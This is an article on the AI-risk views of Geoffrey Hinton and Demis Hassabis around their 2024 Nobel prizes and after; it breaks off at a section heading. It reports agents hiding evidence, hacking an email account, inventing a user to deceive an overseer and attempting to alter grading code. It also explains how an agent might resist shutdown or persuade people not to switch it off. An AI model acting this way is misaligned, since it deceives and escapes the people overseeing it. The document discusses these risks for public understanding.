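# Demis Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton on AI risk during the 2024 Nobel season

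## The two prizes and the first statements of October 2024

Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis are British-born researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). In October 2024 each won a share of a Nobel Prize, Hinton in physics and Hassabis in chemistry. For the rest of the year, interviewers asked both how dangerous AI might become. Both expected large benefits from AI but thought it could do serious harm. They disagreed about which harm deserved the most attention and how confident one could be of avoiding it.

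Hinton, 76, was a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Toronto. He had worked for Google until 2023, when he resigned to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he had no employer in the industry by the time of the prize. Hassabis, 48, had co-founded the London laboratory DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Brain, the Google research group to which Hinton had belonged. Hassabis was chief executive of the merged division, Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind leaders Hassabis and Jumper win Nobel Prize for Chemistry* (Meyer and Kahn, 2024) described its mission as creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can.

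### What the prizes honoured

On 8 October the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences named Hinton and John Hopfield of Princeton University as the physics laureates, for discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible (*They trained artificial neural networks using physics*, 2024). A neural network is a computer system that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Davour (2024), in *They used physics to find patterns in information*, compared ordinary software to a cake recipe with fixed steps. Nobody can write such a recipe for a vague task like naming the objects in a photograph, but a network can learn the task from enough photographs.

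Hopfield's 1982 network could store pictures and restore damaged ones. Hinton and his colleague Terrence Sejnowski built on it to make the Boltzmann machine, which they published in 1985. Each pattern the machine can settle into has an energy, which depends on the values of the machine's nodes (the counterparts of brain cells) and the strengths of the connections between them. Patterns with lower energy are more probable. Training changes the connections until patterns like the training examples are probable, and the machine can then recognise or produce new examples of the same kind.

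These were small systems. Hopfield used 30 nodes, with at most 435 connections, whereas the language models of 2024 could have more than a trillion adjustable values. Nobody sets those values by hand, and researchers have trouble explaining how a large model reaches a given answer. Hetzner (2024), in *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he’s proud*, linked this opacity to the difficulty of controlling such systems.

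The chemistry prize followed on 9 October. One half went to David Baker of the University of Washington, who designs proteins that do not occur in nature. Hassabis and his Google DeepMind colleague John Jumper shared the other half for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. A protein is a long string of amino acids that folds into a shape, which determines what the protein does in the body. Researchers had tried since the 1970s to predict the shape from the string. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports in *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024) that the 2020 version, AlphaFold2, has made it possible to predict the structure of nearly all 200 million known proteins, and that more than two million people have used it. AlphaFold2 is built on neural networks, so Hassabis won for an application of the technology that Hinton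 had helped develop.

The two men used a few more terms when they spoke about danger. Superintelligence is AI more intelligent than the most able people. Misuse is the use of AI for bad ends, such as when a criminal has a chatbot write fraudulent emails. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems more capable than themselves, which could happen even if every user meant well. Keeping a powerful system out of the wrong hands reduces misuse, but it does not help if the system's own makers cannot stop it. An existential threat is a danger to humanity's survival or to its control over its own future.

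### Hinton on 8 October

The call from Stockholm reached Hinton at about one in the morning in a cheap hotel in California. Soon afterwards Adam Smith, who interviews new laureates for the Nobel Prize website, rang him and asked what could be done to allay the fears he had been expressing. In *Geoffrey Hinton Interview* (2024), Hinton first compares AI with climate change, where he said everybody knows the remedy is to stop burning carbon and only the political will is missing. He had no such remedy for AI. He was thinking in particular of the "existential threat of these things getting out of control and taking over", and he thought people had the next few years to find out whether they could deal with it.

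Smith suggested a precedent in the Asilomar conferences, where biologists had met to discuss the dangers of their own new techniques. Hinton called it a good model and was impressed that the scientists had reached agreement. He expected AI to be much harder, because it has many more practical applications than the cloning the biologists were trying to control. The more uses a technology has, the more people stand to lose from restraint. His one concrete proposal was that governments could force the big companies to spend far more on safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and keep them under human control. He said OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, should not be able to put such work "on the back burner".

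Hinton gave reporters more of his reasoning later that day. In the Jersey Evening Post's *Geoffrey Hinton warns of AI’s growing danger after Nobel Prize win* (2024), he says that "quite a few good researchers" believe AI will overtake human intelligence within 20 years. He adds that less intelligent things very seldom control more intelligent ones, which makes one wonder whether AI will take over.

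This argument is a fairly loose analogy. The familiar cases of the more intelligent ruling the less intelligent involve animals and people, whose drives come from evolution. Engineers train AI systems, however, and may learn to shape their goals. The analogy does support the weaker claim that human control can't be taken for granted, and Hinton mostly kept to that. At an online press conference that his university held that day, he said that "no one really knows" whether people will be able to control machines that surpass them in intelligence. The University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024) also reports his conclusion that many of the best young researchers should work on safety, and that governments should make large companies supply the computing those researchers need.

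The second half of that proposal goes beyond what Hinton had told Smith on the telephone, which was that companies should do more safety research with their own resources. At the press conference he also wanted them to equip young researchers, who might well be working somewhere else. ABC News' *AI is having its Nobel moment* reports that only a handful of corporations can afford to build the most powerful systems. Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that even a fairly modest one is well beyond the means of a typical research university. A safety researcher outside the companies may therefore be unable to study the systems that worry Hinton most. Hinton did not say how much computing he had in mind or what kind of law would secure it. Any legislation faced resistance, as Hetzner pointed out. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an AI safety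 bill the month before, and prominent technology investors had lobbied hard against it.

Besides loss of control, Hinton spoke that day of cyber-attacks, phishing, fake videos and political interference, all of them forms of misuse. He did not ask anyone to stop building AI. In a *Globe and Mail* interview quoted in the University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize makes headlines around the world*, he said that AI would do "tremendous good", especially in health care, and that for this reason nobody would ever halt its development. Whether people could keep it safe remained an open question.

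The Canadian technology site BetaKit asked Hinton how he reconciled the prize with his warnings. According to BetaKit's *‘AI godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton co-wins 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (2024), he replied that the Nobel committee had also recognised his advocacy for safety. The official citation does not support this, since it mentions only the science.

### The remark about Sam Altman

Hinton opened the Toronto press conference by thanking his mentors and then his students, who he said were much cleverer than he was and had gone on to achieve a great deal. He followed this with the most quoted sentence of the day: "I'm particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman." He added that he had "better leave it there". The university's published account of the press conference omits the remark about Altman.

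The student was Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who joined three other board members in dismissing Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Sutskever quickly regretted his part in it, and Altman returned to the job within days.

When a reporter asked Hinton to explain himself, he said that OpenAI had set out to develop AGI and make sure it was safe, but that over time Altman had turned out to be "much less concerned with safety than with profits", which Hinton thought unfortunate. OpenAI responded in a statement, which ABC News printed, that it was proud of delivering "the most capable and safest AI systems" and that hundreds of millions of people used them safely every week. The statement does not quite answer Hinton's complaint, which was about how the company ranked its priorities on the way to AGI, not about the safety of a chatbot already on sale. Hinton offered no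 figures, but he had some support from a former team leader at OpenAI, mentioned by Hetzner, who said that Altman had starved the safety team of resources.

The remark was partly mischievous, but it also explains why Hinton kept turning to governments. If commercial pressure could cause a company founded partly for safety to drift from that purpose, then good intentions at the outset were not much of a guarantee of safety, and someone outside the company would have to insist on it.

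### Hassabis and the scientist's tool

Smith telephoned Hassabis the next morning. In *Demis Hassabis Interview* (2024), he asks what the prize means to Hassabis, how tools such as AlphaFold change the position of the individual scientist, what Google DeepMind is like to work at, and whether it matters that the laboratory belongs to a company. He does not ask about danger, though he had asked Hinton directly about his fears the day before. Part of the contrast between a worried Hinton and a hopeful Hassabis in October 2024 therefore comes from the questions each man was asked.

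Hassabis told Smith that he had worked on AI all his life because, if built in the right way, it could be "the ultimate tool to help scientists". He said that AI systems are good at finding patterns and structure in data, but that a human scientist has to work out which question to ask or which hypothesis to test. He expected the best scientists to do remarkable things with such tools, perhaps in smaller teams than before. He made a similar point at his press conference the same day, where, according to Axios' *AI gets its Nobel moment*, he said that human ingenuity comes first and that AI "just sort of analyses data right now".

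Hassabis limited this claim to "right now", and he had qualified the same claim to Smith with "at least for the next foreseeable future". He was describing the technology as it then stood, and his own ambitions went well past it. Lazzaro (2024), in *Nobel win for Google DeepMind cofounder shows progress*, recalled a 2014 interview in which he dreamed of "AI scientists" that would generate and test new hypotheses about disease, the same tasks he reserved for people in 2024. He nevertheless continued to describe AI as a tool. His published conversation with James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, was titled *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), and McDowell (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that he was still working on "the ultimate tool for science" that June.

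A person who thinks of AI as a tool will tend to worry first about misuse, because a tool does harm when someone uses it badly. Hassabis's remarks about danger on 9 October roughly fit this pattern. The Jersey Evening Post's *AI in wrong hands could be ‘used for harm’, warns Sir Demis* reports that at the press conference he called AI a "dual-purpose" technology, one that might be among the most beneficial ever made but that "bad actors" could also use for harm. He said people would have to think very hard about how to allow the good uses while limiting the bad ones. He added that the AI systems of the time were not dangerous, but that this might change as they advanced towards human-level intelligence. The article does not make clear whether a reporter's question prompted any of these remarks. Neither it nor the reports by Axios and Meyer and Kahn mention a question about Hinton, who had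 given his warnings the day before.

The laureates drew opposite conclusions from the fact that modern research needs computing on a scale that private companies can fund. Smith asked Hassabis whether it mattered that Google DeepMind was a private laboratory and not a university. Hassabis thought it didn't, provided the work was rigorous. He said research now needs a great many computers, which are expensive, and he saw no reason not to take the money from the private sector. Hinton had concluded from the same concentration of computing that governments should make the companies share it.

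A longer interview followed on 21 October, and the published version does not mention danger. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*, Hassabis said that AI may be overhyped in the near term because of ChatGPT's success, but is "still massively underrated in the long term". He said scientists did not have to wait for AGI, because existing AI could already transform the search for new drugs. He also imagined artificial intelligence in abundance, and even superintelligence, which "would change the whole world". Hinton had warned about the same prospect two weeks earlier.

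### "Cautious optimism"

Hassabis had answered the question about extinction at some length two months before the prize. On 16 August 2024 the American broadcaster PBS showed a conversation between him and the writer Walter Isaacson, *CEO of Google DeepMind* (2024). Isaacson asked him about a sentence in an open letter he had signed, which stated that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. (Hinton has also signed open letters about a "risk of extinction", as BetaKit noted.) Hassabis said that he had signed to make the subject respectable for public debate. He said that nobody yet knew how large the risk was or when it might arrive, and that controlling advanced systems might even prove simple.

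He then described two risks. Runaway systems might do things nobody intended, and bad actors might use the systems for their own purposes. Either might turn out to be improbable. Given so much uncertainty, he said, the only responsible approach for a scientist was "cautious optimism". He was very confident that human ingenuity would solve the problem, and said he would not otherwise have started on AI 30 years before. But he also said that success was not a given, and he called for research into how the systems represent knowledge, so that people could understand and control them.

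Hassabis supported his caution better than his optimism. His reasons for caution are close to Hinton's, since both men began by admitting that nobody knows how the risk will turn out. For his optimism he offered his trust in human ingenuity and his own career, but his career is evidence of little more than what he believed in the 1990s. The interview is also in some tension with his October description of AI as a tool. He told Isaacson that existing systems were passive, that they lacked planning, memory and the ability to use other software, and that "we need these active systems". AI looked like a tool because it responded only to scientists' questions, and his laboratory was working to remove that limitation. An active system would choose its own steps towards a goal, and Hassabis himself named the danger that it might do "something else on the side".

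Both men ended by asking for more research. Hinton wanted governments to force companies to pay for it, but he did not promise that it would succeed. Hassabis expected it to succeed, and he did not mention forcing companies to fund it when he spoke to Isaacson.

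## The interviews and joint press conference of 6 and 7 December

The laureates travelled to Stockholm for Nobel Week, which ran from 6 to 12 December 2024 and included press events, lectures and ceremonies. On the first day, Hinton and Hassabis each recorded an interview for the Nobel website. Hinton had touched on his reasons for worry in October, and in his interview he had time to go through them in order.

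### Hinton's control argument

In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton began with the short-term risks, which arise while people are still in charge. He had already listed fake videos and phishing in October, and now said that phishing attacks had risen by 1,200% in a year. He added new viruses, which AI might soon make so easy to design that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". He also included job losses and a wider gap between rich and poor, although these can happen without misuse. He was less worried than other people about biased models, because researchers can freeze a model and measure its bias, whereas people behave differently when they realise they are being measured.

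He then turned to the longer-term risk that AI systems take over. His argument has four steps:

1. People are making things more intelligent than themselves.
2. Less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones.
3. AI systems learn from data and nobody programs what they learn, so their makers control them roughly as parents control a child.
4. Nobody knows whether people can stay in control, so basic research on the question should happen now.

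Hinton supported his claim that AI will surpass people by saying that leading researchers disagree about when it will happen but hardly at all about whether it will. This agreement is fairly weak evidence, since people who doubt that a technology can work seldom spend their careers on it. But Hinton's own past mistake was to expect superintelligence too late, and forecasts have moved to earlier dates since he spoke. AI might also be hard to control even if it surpassed people only at planning, persuasion and writing software.

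Hinton said that the only good example he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He played down even that example, saying that the two do not differ much in intelligence and that evolution "had to put a lot of work into making that happen".

The lack of examples is not strong evidence that people would lose control of things cleverer than themselves, because until recently nobody was in a position to try building them. There are also more examples of control than Hinton allowed. Politicians direct scientists who are cleverer than they are, and company owners employ people more able than themselves. But these arrangements depend on laws, salaries and courts, and they work partly because no single employee can outwit everyone else combined. They suggest that control can survive a small gap in intelligence, but are little guide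 to a very large one.

Hinton was still making the same point two years later. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November, he compared supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an adult, except that the difference in intelligence could be much greater. The comparison conveys how large the gap might be but adds no example of what happens when one exists.

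Nobody programs what a neural network learns, so Hinton concluded that its makers can influence it by rewarding good behaviour, punishing bad behaviour and, above all, setting a good example. He complained that the big chatbots learn from everything their makers can collect, including the diaries of serial killers, which no sensible parent would use to teach a child to read.

The comparison with a child is imperfect because developers have some advantages over parents and lack others. Developers can copy a model, run the same test on it thousands of times, examine its connections and start again if they dislike the result. Hinton himself had relied on one of these advantages when he discussed bias. Testing is less useful, however, if a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Parents can also build on the human feelings a child is born with. A neural network does not start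 with these feelings, so the comparison may make control sound easier than it is.

Later experience supports Hinton's doubts about how much reward can achieve. At the lectures in 2026 he shared the stage with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Hinton said that getting a system to produce answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals they intended. Christiano gave an example from a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In his account, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the code-sharing site GitHub to complete a task. It then hid the evidence, hacked an email account and invented a user to persuade the person in charge of the code that all was well. This is only one case, and a long way from a takeover, but Anthropic's training failed to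 prevent behavior the company presumably did not want.

Hinton concluded that anyone who claims it will all be fine is "crazy", and so is anyone who claims AI will inevitably take over. The case for research holds despite most of the objections above, because it requires only a real possibility that people will lose control. The research might still fail or come too late.

### From the baby to "maternal instincts"

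In December 2024 Hinton used a mother and her baby as a rare example of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. By August 2025 he had made that relationship the model for a solution. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he argued at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas, that trying to keep machines permanently subservient would not work. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he wanted developers to give AI "maternal instincts" instead. Contemporary Quotations' *Hinton and AI* quotes him as saying that AI systems must still care about people once they are more powerful, which he called "the only good outcome", and adding, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

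The proposal is attractive because a cleverer system can probably find a way around a restriction it has reason to escape, whereas a mother who cares about her baby is not looking for a way to stop caring. But Hinton's remarks in Stockholm count against the plan. If evolution needed a great deal of work to produce maternal care between two beings of similar intelligence, engineers can hardly expect to produce it easily across a much larger gap. The example shows that such care is possible but gives no method for training it. A system that had only learned to act as if it cared might also earn the same rewards as one that did.

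A baby also probably does not control its mother in the sense that matters here. It can get her to feed it, but it cannot decide where the family lives, and she overrules it many times a day for its own good. Hinton spoke of the child leading the mother, but people in the baby's position would already have lost control of the AI and would depend on its goodwill. In December 2024 he had asked for research into whether people could "stay in control", so by the following August he had accepted a considerably weaker form of safety.

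### What Hassabis hoped for and feared

Hassabis was interviewed on the same day as Hinton. The questions on the Nobel website's page *Demis Hassabis* covered AI's greatest possibilities, how to make sure everyone benefits, and his biggest concerns. He discussed all three subjects at the next day's press events and in 2025.

In *Demis Hassabis explains what can be expected next with his groundbreaking discoveries* (2024), Associated Press footage from 7 December, Hassabis said that drug discovery takes ten years on average. He hoped that within five to ten years AI might reduce this to months, or even weeks. He said his "overarching dream" was still to build AGI and use it to understand the universe.

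According to Agence France-Presse's *Nobel laureates urge strong AI regulation*, Hassabis told the press conference that the underlying issue was what people want to use AI for and how to make sure that all of humanity benefits. TubeGraph's summary of a video of the event adds that DeepMind makes many of its tools and results open source or easy to access. Hinton had said the day before that it was "crazy" to release the weights of large models (the strengths of their connections) because anyone who has them can retrain the model for other purposes. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because AlphaFold does little besides predict the shapes of molecules, whereas a criminal could adapt a large language model to many kinds of harm. Free access to scientific tools helps researchers look for drugs, but it does not address Hinton's worry about inequality because it does nothing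 for workers whose jobs AI has replaced.

Hassabis's main concerns in 2025 were still bad actors and runaway systems, the two risks he had described to Isaacson before the prize. *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI* (Eadicicco and Stewart) and *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) both report these concerns. The two risks closely match the misuse and takeover that Hinton described in Stockholm. The two men differed most clearly on job losses, which Hinton listed among the urgent risks and Hassabis did not greatly fear.

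### Regret

The laureates in physics, chemistry and economics held a joint press conference at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences on 7 December. A reporter asked Hinton whether he had any regrets. According to CKPGToday's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), he replied that he felt no guilty regret, which he described as regret over doing something you knew at the time you shouldn't do. "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again," he said. He added that he wished he had thought about safety earlier, because superintelligence was coming faster than he had expected.

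Hinton had explained this in his interview the day before. He had always thought superintelligence was a long way off and that people could worry about it later. He also recalled that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had hinted in the early 1950s at what would happen once machines became smarter than people. So the idea was available throughout Hinton's career, but he had not paid it much attention. He can reasonably feel regret without guilt, but researchers who build such systems today can no longer say that the danger did not occur to them. Neither could Hassabis in 2024, because he said at the same press conference that the risks of developing such a powerful general-purpose technology had concerned him (Asia Business Daily, 2024). He has to defend his work by arguing that its benefits justify those risks.

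Hinton had become more pessimistic about the outcome by November 2026. Williams (2026) reports in *By 2027 we could witness a Chernobyl of artificial intelligence* that he told the *Guardian* it might have been better for humanity not to develop AI at all, though he denied being a catastrophist and still thought a wonderful future possible. He also said that AI might cause a large accident within a year, such as a temporary failure of electricity grids or financial systems. This is consistent with what he said in Stockholm, because he can have acted reasonably on what he knew in the 1980s and still think the result may be bad.

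### Dates and odds

Hinton told the press conference that superintelligence could arrive in 5 to 20 years. News reports printed this range without a probability, but the day before he had given a 50% chance that AI would become smarter than people in that period. He thought an earlier date was only just possible, so most of the remaining 50% was for later dates. He then remembered that he had made this guess a year earlier, and changed the range to 4 to 19 years. He therefore thought there was a substantial chance that AI would still not have overtaken people in the early 2040s, although the range alone could be read as a deadline.

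According to TubeGraph, Hassabis suggested that superintelligence could come in as little as ten years. Agence France-Presse, CKPGToday and Asia Business Daily do not mention this figure, so it is the least certain of the forecasts, though it falls within Hinton's range. Asia Business Daily reports that Hassabis agreed with Hinton and said that people must take the risks very seriously. TubeGraph's summary also mentions the limited time left for research on understanding and controlling these systems. Agreeing that control is a serious problem does not commit Hassabis to Hinton's claims about babies and mothers, or to his doubts about whether the problem has a solution.

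Both men have since brought their predicted dates forward. Hassabis said in April 2026 that AGI was very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected it in two to three years. Kanchwala notes in *'It's Soon'* that by AGI he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

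Hinton's view changed less. Fortune reported that he told CBS that AGI could arrive in ten years or less. In November 2026 he said he had been telling people that AI might become cleverer than them within ten years, and that it was frightening to hear Christiano say it might happen within 18 months. *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) quotes this remark under a Danish headline in which the prize-winning professor warns that AI will kill us in three years. The three-year figure comes from Christiano, who told the Toronto audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within that time.

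Hassabis, the more hopeful of the two, gives the earlier date, although he is forecasting AI that matches people and Hinton is forecasting AI that surpasses them. His optimism is somewhat harder to defend as a result, because in August 2024 he trusted human ingenuity to solve the problem of control, and he now expects people to have far less time to do it.

In an interview with BBC Radio 4 at the end of December 2024, Hinton estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years. NDTV and Macao News' *AI’s ‘godfather’ thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more* (2024) both presented this as an increase from his earlier 10%. Hinton was more hesitant. Asked whether his view had changed, he answered "Not really, 10% to 20%", and asked whether the odds had gone up, he said "If anything."

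Hinton's forecast of a 50% chance that AI surpasses people within 20 years could plausibly be extended to a two-thirds chance within 30. If extinction could come only from such AI, his total risk of 10% to 20% would then mean a risk of 15% to 30% once it exists. That range would be a little lower if part of his estimate covers people who use weaker AI to design a virus. Either way, he thought humanity would probably survive superintelligence.

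Hassabis has called the risk "non-zero" and declined to give a percentage. This fits the evidence better than Hinton's range does, since nobody has a method for calculating the chance of an unprecedented event. But "non-zero" could mean one in ten or one in a billion, and a government would respond very differently to each. Hinton's range is a personal judgement, but people can at least infer from it how much effort he thinks prevention deserves.

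### National regulation

Both men told the press conference that governments should regulate AI. Hassabis said the hard part was getting the rules right while the technology moved so fast, and that approaches discussed only a few years earlier might no longer fit. He recommended "fast and nimble regulations", with governments starting from existing rules in fields such as healthcare and transport, watching how the technology develops and adapting quickly.

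This approach is practical because a medical regulator, for example, already knows how to judge a diagnostic tool and can examine one that uses AI without waiting for a new law. It works less well for the danger that worried Hinton most. A general-purpose system belongs to no particular field, and its makers could lose control of it during development, before any hospital or transport company has bought it. Adapting the rules after something goes wrong also assumes that people can still correct the mistake.

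Hassabis has largely kept to this position. In June 2026 he asked for "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed", McDowell reported. In October, according to 澎湃新闻, he told the *Wall Street Journal* that laws rushed through before people understand the technology would almost certainly be wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. He has a point about bad laws, but his position is hard to reconcile with his own forecast. If AGI is two to three years away, a government that waits until it understands the technology may have no rules in place when AGI arrives.

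Hinton's proposals have become more specific. In October 2024 he wanted governments to make companies pay for safety research. Two years later, after a closed briefing for American senators, he supported something like the approval process for new medicines (虎嗅网, *Hinton最新访谈*, 2026). A developer would have to gather evidence that a powerful model was safe, and independent assessors would have to examine it before release. He thought governments might have only a year or two to prepare.

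Hinton and Hassabis both drew on medical regulation. Hassabis wanted health regulators to extend their rules to the AI products in their field, while Hinton wanted AI companies to prove their models safe, as drug companies must do with drugs. Hinton's plan would cover general-purpose systems, but it depends on tests that may not exist. A drug trial tests for harm in patients with a particular illness, whereas assessors of a general-purpose model would have to anticipate a huge range of uses. Approval before release also would not cover a model that a company used only internally.

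### Autonomous weapons

Hinton called autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision each time, a short-term danger. He told the press conference that "there isn't going to be any regulation there". He said that governments were unwilling to regulate themselves and pointed out that European rules on AI specifically exempt military uses. He also described an arms race between the major suppliers, including the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Israel and "possibly even Sweden, though I don't ...".

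He wanted governments to force companies to make commercial AI safer. That approach fails for such weapons because governments are the customers. A country that gave them up alone would also fear giving its rivals an advantage, so any effective limit would probably need an international agreement.

In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, as Eadicicco and Stewart reported. Hassabis had once treated military use as an ethical red line, and TIME (2025) reports that he justified the change by the need to defend democratic values. The argument has some force, since a democracy that refuses to build such weapons does not prevent an authoritarian state from building them. But it gives companies in democratic countries a reason to join the arms race that Hinton had described, and it does not make the weapons easier to control.

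## The televised discussion of 9 December, where they disagreed in person

Two days after the press conference, Hinton and Hassabis met again on *Nobel Minds*, a television programme in which the year's laureates discuss their work. Zeinab Badawi hosted it in the library of the Royal Palace in Stockholm. According to the University of Toronto's *In photos*, they recorded it on 9 December with Hassabis's fellow chemistry laureate David Baker, the medicine laureate Gary Ruvkun, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. An automatic transcript on the note-taking site Coconote does not label the speakers, but Badawi addresses Hinton and Hassabis by name often enough to show which of them made most of their remarks about AI.

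### How good AI already was

Badawi began by asking Hinton how the brain works. Hinton said nobody knows, but that building systems like GPT-4, one of the language models behind ChatGPT, had taught researchers a lot. He said the big chatbots have about a trillion connections and the brain has 100 trillion, yet the chatbots know far more than any one person. When Badawi suggested that nothing had bettered the brain, Hinton replied that "we've been bettered already", at least in knowledge, and called GPT-4 "a not very good expert at everything".

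Badawi asked Hassabis whether he agreed. "I think so," he said, and went on to talk about how neuroscience had inspired AI. She then asked whether machines would outsmart people, and when. Hinton answered that they already surpassed people in knowledge. He repeated that leading experts differed only on when machines would surpass people in general intelligence too, and this time he included "people like Demis" among those experts. Asked whether machines would then boss people about, Hinton said that was the question, and that people needed to do a lot of research right away on "how we remain the bosses".

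Badawi told Hassabis he had not answered, and asked whether machines could outwit people to the point of ruling them. Hassabis began with "No", and said he disagreed with Hinton because existing systems were "still not that good". They could talk and had quite a lot of knowledge, but they were weak at planning, reasoning, imagination and creativity. He expected them to improve rapidly, and said what happened then would depend on how people designed them and how society decided to use them.

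Badawi had asked about the future, but Hassabis's "No" was about the present, and he did not dispute Hinton's expectation that machines would surpass people. The two men also disagreed less about the AI of 2024 than it seemed, since Hinton had praised GPT-4's knowledge and Hassabis criticised its planning and reasoning. An encyclopedia also contains more than any one person knows, and nobody worries about controlling it. Planning and reasoning matter much more for loss of control, and Hassabis described GPT-4's abilities in those areas fairly.

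That description was soon out of date. In a discussion at Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that coding and mathematics were easier to automate than natural science because a system can check its answers without waiting for an experiment. He thought AI still could not come up with the right question or hypothesis, which he called the highest level of scientific creativity. By June, McDowell reported, he considered AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, "genuinely useful" in people's work.

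Hinton went further in November 2026, when Margaret Hoover interviewed him for the PBS programme *Firing Line*. In 观察者网's Chinese translation of the interview, *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), he says that AI is already better at mathematics than almost all mathematicians and writes nearly all the code at Anthropic. Advanced mathematics and large programs both require long chains of reasoning and a lot of planning, so at least two of the weaknesses Hassabis listed had largely gone. Hinton added that most professional mathematicians expect AI to develop branches of mathematics that people cannot understand, within ten years at the latest. If they are right, creativity will not remain unique to humans for long either.

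Hassabis was therefore right that the systems were weak and that they would improve rapidly. But their rapid improvement made their weakness a poor reason for reassurance, and any comfort people took from GPT-4's failings in December 2024 lasted less than two years.

### What the other laureates thought

Ruvkun thought the others were overrating people. He said that people also make things up and that social networks spread their false ideas, so AI has a fairly low standard to meet.

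The next speaker, almost certainly Baker, called his own view contrarian. He said people have always built things that outperform them, such as cars, planes, computers, and Hassabis's programs for chess and Go. He thought people accepted this without worrying about losing control. Badawi pointed out that a human pilot still sits in the cockpit. Her reply shows the weakness of the comparison, because a plane is better than its pilot at flying but doesn't choose where to go. People have kept control of such machines by being better at everything else, including deciding what the machine is for. Hinton was worried about machines that surpass people at those things too.

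One of the economists, probably Acemoglu, took the opposite view to Ruvkun. He called people "incredibly underrated" because they adapt and learn as communities. He worried less about AI turning on anyone than about the people controlling it, including the "Dr. Do-Goods" who do huge damage while believing they are helping. Another guest agreed that the danger came from the people using the tools, and the conversation turned to nuclear weapons and how close the Cuban missile crisis had come to catastrophe.

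This is a good argument for dealing with misuse first, and Hinton said in the same programme that misuse was the more urgent risk. But it gives little reason to think AI won't take over later. The two dangers can also combine, since someone who builds a powerful agent to do harm may be no better at controlling it than anyone else.

Hoover put a stronger version of the objection to Hinton in 2026. She quoted the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who accepts that AI carries urgent risks but thinks people exaggerate the threat of extinction and that this leads to bad policy. Hinton replied by contrasting experts who had left AI companies to warn the public with people who say there is no risk and have a financial interest in saying so. That does not answer Li, who had not said there was no risk. Her complaint is about where governments should direct their attention, and to answer it Hinton would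 have to show that work on AI takeover deserves the attention it takes from other problems.

The panel later returned to the harm AI might do while people are still firmly in charge. Badawi asked Hinton whether higher productivity would be good for society. Hinton said it ought to be, but repeated his worry about inequality and added that a wider gap between the rich and people who lose their jobs would be "fertile ground for fascism". Another guest recalled that early in the Industrial Revolution some workers' real wages fell to a third of their former level within 20 years, and that conditions took 90 years to improve. Hassabis agreed that spreading the benefits was a problem for society that technology would not solve, and none of the speakers relied on the market alone to fix it.

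### From goals to takeover

During the programme, Hinton described how a machine might take control without anyone intending it. He said that AI systems will become agents that act in the world, that people will give them goals, and that the agents may decide they can achieve those goals better "if they just brush us aside and get on with it".

In his interview three days earlier, he had based his argument on how rarely the less intelligent control the more intelligent. This argument is more specific because it explains why an AI might resist control. A company might tell a very capable agent to keep a data centre running as cheaply as possible. The staff can switch the agent off or change its instructions, and either would stop it from meeting its goal. An agent that plans well enough will notice this and may try to prevent it, even without malice or a love of power. Nearly any other goal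 would give it a similar reason, so its makers cannot avoid the problem just by choosing a goal that sounds harmless.

The argument depends on the agent pursuing its goal persistently, instead of answering a request and stopping. That condition is becoming easier to meet, because agents that work for a long time without help are more useful and companies want to sell them. The argument also depends on the agent not having learned to treat human correction as part of its job. Hassabis's point about design matters here, since developers can try to train an agent to let people stop it. Hinton doubts that they can know whether they have succeeded, because nobody programs what a neural network learns.

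Finally, the agent has to be able to get its way. Hoover asked Hinton why people could not just keep an off switch. Hinton answered that someone would have to control the switch, and that a superintelligence would be persuasive enough to talk that person out of using it. This is a good reason to give several people the power to shut the agent down independently, since persuading all of them would be harder. That would still fail if the agent could copy itself elsewhere first.

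Hinton also told Hoover about a recent incident in which, by his account, a group of agents escaped their restrictions, learned to communicate with each other and decided to cheat to earn their reward. They tried to break into another company's computers to find the code that graded their work and change it. This roughly fits the early steps of the argument he had made in Stockholm, because the agents had a goal and treated a safeguard as an obstacle to it. But they were well short of superintelligence, and cheating on a test is much easier than taking over from people who are trying to stop you.

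### Who would cooperate, and on what

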